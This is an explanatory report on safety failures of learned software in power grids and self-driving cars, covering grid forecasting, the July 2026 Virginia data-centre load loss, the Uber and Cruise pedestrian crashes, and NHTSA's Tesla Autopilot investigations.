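# Safety failures of AI systems in power grids and autonomous vehicles

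## What AI does in cars and power grids, and who records its failures

In this report, artificial intelligence means software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by an engineer. Such software now drives robotaxis in several American cities, helps human drivers stay in their lane, and forecasts a region's electricity use for the next day. A mistake in any of these tasks can injure people or leave them without power.

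AI has more direct control in autonomous vehicles than in power grids. Software in a robotaxi decides many times a second where the vehicle goes. In a grid control room, a learned model mostly supplies a number or suggestion that a person or conventional software then acts on. The public also learns far more about failures in cars, because American regulators require companies to report crashes of automated cars individually, while no comparable national rule covers bad predictions in a control room.

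### From sensor data to steering

Engineers usually divide driving into four stages. Perception turns the raw output of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions and speeds, such as a lorry 40 metres ahead or a pedestrian on the kerb. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths, each with a probability. Planning picks a path for the car that keeps clear of those predicted positions and obeys traffic law. Control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the loop starts again a fraction of a second later.

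Perception is almost entirely learned. Engineers train a neural network, a large adjustable mathematical function, on huge numbers of labelled examples instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. Prediction is mostly learned too. Planning varies by company and often mixes learned components with hand-written rules, while control usually still relies on ordinary feedback engineering, like that used in cruise control. Some newer designs, including Tesla's, train a network to handle most of the steps from camera images to a path. This blurs the boundaries between stages and makes it harder for an investigator to tell which one went wrong.

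Each stage treats the output of the previous stage as correct. If the perception stage classifies a slow-moving object as stationary, even a faultless planner will choose a bad path.

The products on sale fall into two families, distinguished by who watches the road. Driver assistance steers and brakes while a human supervises at all times. An automated driving system performs the whole driving task without a human watching the road, but only within its operating conditions, which are the roads, weather, speeds and situations it was designed for. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5, with driver assistance at Level 2 and below and automated driving systems at Level 3 and above. Both families may use much the same sensors and networks. When driver assistance can't handle a situation, the person in the driver's seat must take over, with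 no guarantee of a warning. A robotaxi has nobody in that seat, so it needs a safe fallback of its own, such as pulling over. Its operator usually adds remote assistance, in which staff answer the car's queries from a distance without steering it directly.

### How a grid stays in balance

The wires of a power grid store almost no electricity, so generation has to match demand from moment to moment. The grid's frequency shows how closely they match. North American generators spin in sync to produce current that alternates 60 times a second. They slow down when demand exceeds supply, which lowers the frequency, and speed up when demand falls below supply. A drop of about half a hertz is enough to trigger emergency measures.

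A grid operator balances electricity supply and demand across a region. This work begins days ahead with a load forecast, a prediction of demand, which the operator uses to decide which power plants must be ready. Engineers call this step commitment. It must happen early because a large steam plant can take many hours to start. The operator then adds reserves, spare capacity that can respond within minutes, to cover forecast errors and sudden breakdowns. Under the N-1 rule, the grid must keep working after the loss of any single major component.

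On the day itself, dispatch software resets power plants' output every few minutes, and automatic controls adjust it every few seconds. Control room staff watch voltages and line loadings and step in when necessary. Their last resort is load shedding, cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running.

Automatic protection works faster than any of this. Relays measure current and voltage on each line and open a circuit breaker when they detect a short circuit. When a line failed in Virginia in July 2026, the relays cleared the fault in two to three cycles of the current, or 33 to 50 milliseconds (Wharton, 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*). That is too fast for a person to decide, and the relays follow fixed settings that engineers calculate in advance.

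Power grids use machine learning mainly for forecasting, and have done so for a long time. Researchers were already investigating neural networks for load forecasting in 1990 (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications*). In *AI in Grid Operations and Planning*, slides from the New England grid operator, Zheng calls load forecasting the most successful use of AI in grid operations.

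*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, gives the best view of what one control room actually runs. ERCOT had built two forecasting tools, one for how much charge the state's batteries hold and one for the demand of large flexible customers. Both update hourly and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. Each averages the results of seven fairly conventional learning methods, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. Another tool, to catch market prices based on faulty input data, was still in development. ERCOT's existing rule-based check could miss such errors for more than six months. The other uses the review describes are only possibilities, including language models that would recommend load shedding to operators in an emergency. ERCOT judges that the probabilistic nature of language models limits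 their reliability in critical applications.

Elsewhere, too, much of the technology was still only planned. In an expert survey, *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024), about 35% of respondents rated outage management, planning and the effects of weather as high priorities that nobody had yet put into practice. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, concluded from its own trials that the technology has enormous potential that "will not be fully realized overnight" (*Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

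None of these accounts describes a learned model controlling a breaker, but a forecast can still limit what operators are able to do later. If a load forecast is well below the true demand, the operator commits too few plants, and by the time the control room sees the gap, the missing plants may be hours away from producing anything, as happened in recent winter storms.

### Three kinds of failure

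Conventional safety engineering developed around parts that break, such as the joint that failed on the Virginia line. One of the line's conductors pulled free of the metal sleeve that held it, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the joint overheat. The utility inspected the other bolts and X-rayed the other sleeves, and engineers can also estimate how often such joints fail.

A functional insufficiency is harmful behaviour that occurs when nothing in a system is broken but its design does not handle the situation. In December 2023, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix struck a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across two lanes. Minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. The sensors worked and both cars detected it, but Waymo said its software predicted the pickup's motion wrongly because the two trucks were oddly oriented. An inspection would have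 found no defect in either car, because both were working as they had been trained to.

The remaining kind of failure is a mismatch between a system and its human supervisor, in which each might perform acceptably alone but the combination fails. For example, a driver assistance system may keep its lane without trouble for an hour, and the driver's attention drifts to a phone. The car then approaches a stopped fire engine and does not brake. The driver needs two or three seconds to look up and understand, but the car will hit the fire engine sooner than that. The maker can say that the manual told the driver to watch the road, and the driver can say that the car had given no cause for worry. Similarly, a control room operator who has seen a forecast come out right on 300 ordinary days has little practice at doubting it on the day it is wrong.

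Many functional insufficiencies of learned systems stem from distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is used in. Training adjusts a model until its average error is small on examples drawn from some distribution of situations, P. If the model is then used in a different distribution, Q, a small average error under P does little to ensure that it will handle cases that are common in Q but were rare or absent in P.

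Sometimes the inputs are unlike the training data, as with a pickup travelling backwards or a cold spell outside the range of the training years. In other cases the inputs look familiar, but the outcomes that follow from them have changed. Once thousands of homes have replaced gas boilers with heat pumps, they use more electricity on a winter morning at minus five degrees, and a model trained on earlier years will underestimate demand. ERCOT acknowledges this problem, listing continuous tuning among the drawbacks of using models because the grid keeps changing. Average accuracy hides these errors, since a forecast can be excellent over a whole year and badly wrong on the one day when reserves are thin.

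The two Phoenix collisions also show a common-cause failure, in which several units fail together because they share a flaw or a dependency. Two human drivers who misjudge the same tow truck make separate mistakes, but the two robotaxis made the same mistake because they ran the same software, and the rest of the fleet could have made it too.

### Who keeps the record

The record for vehicles is fairly rich because several bodies contribute to it for different reasons. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigates a small number of crashes, taking a year or more over each, and publishes a finding on probable cause. It can recommend changes but not order them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle regulator, covers more crashes. Since 2021, its standing order has required companies to report crashes in which an automated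 driving system or Level 2 driver assistance was running within 30 seconds of the impact. The severity threshold for reporting is lower for automated driving systems.

Manufacturers also file recalls with NHTSA for safety defects, which they often fix with a software update, and NHTSA can open a recall query to investigate whether the fix worked. Waymo filed a recall over the towed pickup in February 2024, which put the failure on the public record as a defect even though no part had broken. States also issue permits. California requires separate permits for testing and commercial service, requires companies to report collisions, and can suspend a company it judges unsafe.

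The federal crash reports count crashes but not miles driven, so they can't be used on their own to calculate a crash rate. Companies can withhold parts of the narrative as confidential business information. A manufacturer whose cars transmit data automatically will learn of and report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. A crash report also shows only that a system was switched on, not that it caused the crash.

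Utilities and grid operators must report large disturbances to the US Department of Energy and to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid. The reporting thresholds are based on physical consequences, such as megawatts lost or customers cut off. The records can be very detailed. For the July 2026 event in Virginia, the presentation by Wharton and the utility Dominion gives the timing of breaker operations to the second, the size of the fault current, the voltage at about twenty substations and the state of the bolts. It doesn't mention learned models, and there is no reason to think that one played a part. But if a poor forecast from a learned model did start an event, the records would probably still describe it as a shortage of generation or an error in the load forecast, without noting what kind of software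 had produced the forecast.

*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) reports one expert's view that most utilities would be unable to trace afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. If that estimate is anywhere near right, utilities might not be able to identify an AI failure even when asked, and the small number on record is very weak evidence of how many have occurred on the grid.

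New York has made the most direct attempt to find out what AI utilities are using. On 17 September 2026, the state's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses and their policies for governing them within 60 days, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission is worried about risks including hallucinations (confident false output from a model), misconfiguration, cyberattack and "functional brittleness". It defines an AI system broadly as any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" towards goals that people set. Read literally, this would include a load forecasting program from the 1990s. That breadth seems useful because older models can fail too.

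Utilities must also state whether each model is classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), and must report twice a year. Some uses are already public. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections and spotting equipment trouble early, and the New York Power Authority has applied it to drone data to manage vegetation. National Grid, another large utility in the state, said it would supply its inventory.

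The 60 days ended on 16 November 2026. News coverage had not described any replies by early December, though the commission's docket may well contain them. Even a full set of replies would only list uses of AI. Under the reported terms, a utility that predicts outages with a neural network would have to say so, but not how often the network had been wrong or what happened as a result.

### Data centres as a load on the grid

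Some grid incidents reported in the news as AI incidents involve the electricity data centres use rather than any decision made by AI. The largest so far began with the broken Virginia line. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, reported that 3 gigawatts of demand was lost within seconds. PJM and Dominion later reviewed the incident and raised the figure to about 3.8 gigawatts, more than a fifth of the demand in Dominion's zone at the time.

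According to Dominion's preliminary timeline, the line opened at 07:56:09 on 22 July 2026. Automatic equipment then tried several times to reconnect it, which is routine because many faults clear by themselves, but this one had not. The data centres' protection systems responded to the disturbed voltage by switching the sites to backup generators, and Dominion logged a loss of 2,970 megawatts at 07:56:33. The drop in demand raised voltage across the area, which caused the loss of another 1,099 megawatts, logged at 07:57:40. The two losses add up to more than the reviewed total, and PJM's readings show the full drop by 07:56:45, before Dominion logged the second loss.

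Frequency reached 60.092 hertz. PJM reduced generation and brought its imbalance within limits in nine minutes, while the standard allows 30. The data centres returned to the grid within half an hour. The utility's protection worked as designed throughout, and PJM considered the customers' equipment to be the problem. *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, on the operator's news site PJM Inside Lines, quotes Emanuel Bernabeu, the chair of PJM's operating committee, as saying that data centres should stay connected through a fault that clears normally and that these disconnect too early.

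This was a common-cause failure in the strict sense, because many separate buildings with similarly sensitive settings responded together to one disturbance. The failure of a single line removed demand equal to several times the output of a large power station. Fixed protection settings caused the drop, and no learned model was involved in the decision. The label "AI load" is also imprecise, since these sites carry a large part of the world's ordinary internet traffic too, and neither PJM nor Dominion has said what share of the lost demand came from AI.

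The problem was also known from two earlier events in the same zone, in July 2024 and February 2025, which had each shifted about 1,500 megawatts. When the third event occurred, NERC's reliability standards did not apply to data centres. Six days earlier, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity, had ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards for such loads by the end of 2026.

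In September PJM proposed its own requirement that large computing sites stay connected through routine faults (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events*, 2026). NERC and PJM both put proposals before the commission in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026). As of August, NERC planned to wait until a further standard in 2027 to set the minimum voltage and frequency swings that a data centre must tolerate, the central issue in the July event.

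## Two pedestrian collisions: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

Investigators have reconstructed two collisions between automated cars and pedestrians in steps of a tenth of a second or less. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, another car hit a woman in San Francisco, and a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, then ran over her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet. Uber sold its driverless car unit in 2020, and General Motors gave up on Cruise's robotaxis in 2024. Both collisions are unusually well documented because the cars logged almost everything their sensors and software produced. There is no public record this detailed of a learned model's mistake in a power grid.

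### Tempe, March 2018

The Uber car was a Volvo XC90 with a lidar on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. Its automated driving system, which was still in development, did all the driving on routes Uber had mapped in advance, while a paid operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. At 9:58 pm on 18 March the car was on its second lap of an 11-mile test loop, on a lit road with a 45 mph limit. Herzberg was walking across the road from the central reservation, pushing a bicycle. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further on.

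The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the Uber collision for 20 months. The following sequence comes from the car's log, as reported in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software labelled Herzberg | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
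| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, switching several times | Stationary or along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
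| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking held back |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm and gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel |

From 1.5 seconds onwards, the car slowed slightly for a right turn on its planned route, not in response to Herzberg.

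The changing labels mattered because the software used them to predict where an object would go. It combined the object's past positions with a goal typical of its class. For example, it normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it lay directly in the car's path.

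Whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the positions it had recorded under the old one. A single position gives no speed or direction, so after most changes the software treated Herzberg as stationary. If a label lasted a few tenths of a second, the software assumed she was following the lane and predicted a path parallel to the car's. She was walking across the road the whole time, but no prediction put her in the car's lane until a second and a half before the collision.

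Herzberg might have survived if the software had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only from movement measured while the person remained classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. The NTSB attributed this to a design that made no allowance for jaywalking. Uber knew that people jaywalk. Its training course for operators used motorised dummies to practise for it, operators said they met jaywalkers routinely, and the company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

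Once the software determined that Herzberg was in the car's path, it delayed braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. The delay applied in emergencies, defined as situations that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, although no alarm told her to. Uber's engineers wanted to prevent false detections from making the car brake hard unnecessarily. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within those limits. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

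Even without the pause, braking within Uber's limits would have slowed the car by only about 8 mph before it hit her. The car had 1.2 seconds left, and braking that builds up at 5 metres per second cubed takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake had no such limits, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the Volvo's brake module could not choose between commands from two sources. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The emergency brake engaged 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 simulations because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an obvious interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle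 testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy and a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. It seems that even a car that recognised the danger as late as Uber's did could have spared her life by braking hard at once.

### The operator and the company

The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. On the first lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She looked down again 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react. Investigators who went there at the same hour found that the street lights would have lit Herzberg's path well enough, although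 the road looks very dark in the dashcam video.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to monitor a machine less carefully when it seldom fails. Uber had made this more likely. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. It filmed every operator but rarely checked the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage before the crash.

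The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and traced all of these to an inadequate safety culture. The unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

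Listing the operator first among the causes is defensible, since she broke a clear rule. But Uber's infrequent video checks had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Another operator would probably have been looking down sooner or later when the software failed.

Uber stopped all public testing the next day. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car carried two people and a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. The new software kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and it could predict jaywalking. Uber also removed the one-second pause, quadrupled the limit on how fast braking could increase, and let the car brake hard to soften an impact. Engineers changed the frequency of Uber's radars so that Volvo's emergency brake could stay on. Uber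 set up a separate safety department as well. In Uber's own simulation, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped in time.

In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The NTSB could not determine whether Herzberg failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to stop. Nobody tested the operator for drugs. Company policy required a test, but a police specialist who examined her saw no reason for one. Published timings also differ slightly. *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, Urbanism Next's database entry on the NTSB's early findings, says the system first detected Herzberg 6 seconds before impact and recognized the emergency 1.3 seconds before impact. The NTSB's final report revised these figures to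 5.6 and 1.2 seconds.

### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators after the San Francisco crash, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed the law firm's report with a state regulator, with a redacted version of Exponent's study attached. Cruise did not ask either firm to judge its safety engineering. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the two firms' timelines and judged the safety engineering himself.

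At about 9:29 pm on 2 October, an empty Cruise robotaxi was waiting at a red light at Market Street, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. The light turned green ten seconds before the robotaxi hit a woman. About two seconds after the light changed, she stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The robotaxi's software had been tracking her for half a minute and had correctly labelled her a pedestrian. A learned model predicted that she would be out of the robotaxi's lane before it arrived, so the car kept accelerating, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph in the 2.6 seconds she took to cross the lane.

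That prediction was correct, though Koopman argues that speeding up towards someone in a crosswalk may have broken California traffic law. The woman then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. With 4.8 seconds left, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The software did not respond because it checked other people's paths for conflicts with the robotaxi's path, not with each other.

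The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. It carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds, then threw her into the robotaxi's lane. She landed 21.5 feet ahead of the robotaxi, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. By then the robotaxi's software was tracking her only intermittently. It ordered braking and steering 0.25 seconds before impact, in response to an unidentified object in the road. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, 0.5 mph below its peak speed. The Nissan's driver fled.

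Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have missed her if it had begun to brake 0.78 seconds before impact, at the moment she landed. But it concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had responded to the Nissan hitting her, and that reasonable human drivers would probably not have avoided it either. Koopman disagrees about the car, and Exponent's figures seem to support him, because a computer that started braking when the Nissan struck her would have had almost four times as long as it needed.

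The comparison with human drivers is closer. Exponent assumes that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. A driver who responded to the Nissan's impact in 2 seconds would have braked with 0.9 seconds left, just in time. Most drivers would have been slower, and some would not have reacted at all to a collision in the next lane.

### How pulling over became the harmful act

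The robotaxi's collision detection system then used the last tracked position of whatever the vehicle had struck to determine which part of the vehicle had been hit. The woman lay so low and so close that the lidars could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The tracked position was therefore wrong, and the software recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one.

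A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but Cruise had ranked side impacts as less severe, so the robotaxi's response to this one was to pull over into the outermost lane. Its front wheel ran over the woman, and it stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About 0.05 seconds later, it started moving again.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so it had no need to move. But the digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. The car reached 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. Her body resisted its motion, and one wheel began to spin. A monitor for mechanical faults detected the mismatch between the wheels and triggered a stop, bringing the car to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact, about 20 feet further on. It might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout,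 but the software detected them only briefly and never labelled or tracked them.

Pulling over is usually right after a minor collision because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or hold up an ambulance. Cruise had already faced heavy criticism in San Francisco because its stalled cars blocked traffic and hindered emergency crews. Koopman suspects that this criticism influenced the design, though the two studies contain no direct evidence of it. The industry calls such a safe fallback a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if the remaining risk is not minimal.

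The manoeuvre is safe only if nobody is in front of the car or under it. After a collision, the car has to check this with the same sensors and software that just failed to prevent the crash, and its own body may hide the victim. The missing pedestrian label made no difference, because Cruise's software treated anything it hit that was not a vehicle as a possible person. The car moved because it had the pedestrian's position wrong and its map was faulty. If Cruise had required the car to stay still after hitting a possible person until a human had checked, neither error would have made it move.

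Koopman recommends waiting for remote assistance, and in this case the wait would have been short because staff in Arizona were connected to the car within five seconds. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one of them could see and hear the bumps and another saw that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them to confirm this. Blocking traffic for a few seconds seems far better than dragging the pedestrian.

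The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and his chief operating officer decided against it, citing the cars' overall safety record, and the fleet stayed on the road for another three weeks. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Although the crash was rare, the flaw was a common-cause risk because the cars shared it, and Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles over it.

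### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise's leaders learned of the dragging within hours. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood on the night of the crash, but the information did not reach the leaders. At 3:45 am an engineer worked out what had happened from data held by the remote assistance centre and posted it in a company chat channel. More than 100 people attended a 6 am meeting where it was discussed.

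Senior managers then decided not to correct what the company had told the press, and its staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. A company lawyer described the dragging as the "biggest issue" in a meeting to prepare for a call with NHTSA, but nobody from Cruise mentioned it on the call.

| Date (2023) | Recipient | What Cruise disclosed |
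|---|---|---|
| 3 October | City transport, police and fire officials | Full video, with a discussion of the dragging |
| 3 October | NHTSA, on a video call | Video that kept cutting out, with no mention of the dragging; full video sent that afternoon |
| 3 October | California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | No spoken mention of the dragging; how much of the video officials saw is disputed |
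| 3 October | NHTSA, first written report | Dragging omitted |
| 10 October | NHTSA, second written report | Dragging omitted, "no updates" |
| 13 to 16 October | DMV | Full video |
| 2 November | NHTSA, third written report | Dragging included, along with the recall |

NHTSA's rules call for a description of events after a crash as well as before it. A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and a senior lawyer and the communications director approved it. The DMV, which said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

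Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. In its account, Cruise's staff meant to play the full video without explaining it and wait for questions, but poor internet connections disrupted the playback. That may explain the calls but not the written reports. The firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, did not interview any regulators, and could not determine which video the DMV had seen. Smith (2024), writing at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover those at General Motors.

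The finding on intent now looks too generous. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million that September for incomplete crash reports. Fortune (2024) reported that the alleged cover-up could bring a separate $1.5 million fine in California, and that Cruise had offered $75,000. The state's utilities commission, which licenses paid rides, settled for $112,500.

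These sums were small for a company owned by General Motors. Losing its permits did Cruise far more damage, and it halted driving nationwide. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. Cruise accepted the law firm's findings, updated its software and created the post of chief safety officer. It later returned to some cities with human drivers on board, but never restarted its driverless service. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

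### The crashes compared

Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the Cruise crash. Both crashes resulted from functional insufficiencies. The sensors detected the person several seconds before impact, but the software then lost information it already had. Uber's engineers had written a rule that discarded a person's past positions when the software changed that person's classification. Cruise's software tracked the woman well while she walked normally but could not follow her once the Nissan had hit her. Neither system had a reliable equivalent of a human driver's assumption that a pedestrian who disappears from view is still nearby.

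In both cases, too, a feature meant to prevent a common nuisance made a rare event worse. Uber's cars delayed braking to avoid false alarms, and Cruise's cars pulled over to avoid blocking the road. Engineers and the public see such nuisances often, but the situation in which the feature is dangerous may never come up in testing. Uber may also have overestimated the trade-off. After removing the delay, it reported no increase in false alarms, although its cars were then driving at no more than 25 mph.

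The biggest difference between the two crashes was that Uber had a safety operator in the car and Cruise did not. Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, and that one could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the robotaxi's first impact. The Tempe crash is a reason to doubt the claim about the first impact, since Uber's operator was not watching the road. Koopman is very probably right about the dragging, because even a distracted driver would have felt the car run over something.

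The investigations also differed in independence. The NTSB examined Uber's management as well as its software and published what it found. Exponent worked for Cruise, relied on data that Cruise supplied, and had no mandate to review the company's safety culture. It did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software design and did not calculate how much less forceful the first impact would have been if the car had braked earlier. Koopman advises readers to assume that both studies Cruise commissioned show the company in the best possible light. The studies explain in detail how the robotaxi came to move with a woman underneath it, but they contain much less about why Cruise had allowed a car to move off by itself after hitting what might be a person.

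## Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving: failures under human supervision

Tesla relies on its customers to watch the road while its software drives, a job Uber paid people to do. Tesla has sold two driver assistance products in the United States. Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD), which Tesla now labels "Supervised", also makes turns and responds to traffic lights. Both are Level 2 systems, so the driver remains responsible for the car. Tesla's robotaxi service, however, uses an automated driving system.

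### Why a reliable system is hard to supervise

A supervised car crashes when the software makes a dangerous mistake and the driver fails to correct it in time. If the software makes *e* such mistakes per million miles and the driver misses a fraction *m* of them, the car crashes *e × m* times per million miles. Better software reduces *e* but can increase *m* because drivers come to trust it, so crashes can become more frequent even as the software improves. In a hypothetical example, an early version makes 100 mistakes per million miles and a wary driver misses 1% of them, which results in one crash. A later version makes only 10 mistakes, but a more trusting driver misses 20% of them, which results in two crashes.

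There are good reasons to expect *m* to rise. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people watching for rare signals start to miss more of them within about half an hour. Drivers also lose practice at correcting the software. If it makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, a typical American driver will have to correct it about once a year.

A supervisor also needs time to take over because, unlike someone already steering, they may not know where the other cars are. In simulator experiments, drivers often need two or three seconds to take over after an alarm, and longer if they are holding a phone. At 65 mph, a car travels nearly 290 feet in three seconds. If the software hasn't detected the hazard, it may not sound an alarm.

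The best evidence from real crashes is NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the crash analysis from its Autopilot investigation. Investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 crashes where a Tesla on Autopilot hit something in its path. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 where it was visible for more than ten seconds. It was visible for less than two seconds in only eight.

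Investigators could tell what the driver did in 135 crashes. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78%, the driver steered that late or not at all. These drivers had satisfied the attention checks Tesla used at the time.

These figures don't show how often Autopilot users stop paying attention, because they exclude drivers who braked in time to avoid a crash. NHTSA also gave no matching figures for Teslas driven manually, whose drivers also crash through inattention. But five seconds is ample time for most attentive drivers to react, so slow reactions alone can't explain most of these crashes. For power grids, regulators publish no comparable data on how quickly control room staff notice a bad forecast.

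### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA has opened several overlapping cases on Tesla's driver assistance.

| Subject | Opened | Cars covered | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot and driver attention | 2021, upgraded June 2022 | 2,031,220 | Closed April 2024, after a recall |
| Whether the Autopilot recall worked | April 2024 | 2,031,220 | Apparently still open |
| FSD in poor visibility | October 2024, upgraded March 2026 | 3,203,754 | Apparently still open |
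| FSD and traffic violations | October 2025 | 2,882,566 | Apparently still open |

The first case began after Teslas crashed at scenes where emergency crews were working. NHTSA eventually reviewed 956 crashes, reported up to August 2023, in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), reports that investigators set aside 489 of them, mostly because data were lacking, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. The 489 included 75 crashes involving FSD.

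The remaining 467 fell into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard. In 145, the car ran off a wet or otherwise slippery road. In the other 111, the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer by accident. Turning the wheel hard enough cancelled the steering but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering. Investigators studied 55 of these cases closely, and in 43 the car crashed within five seconds of the cancellation.

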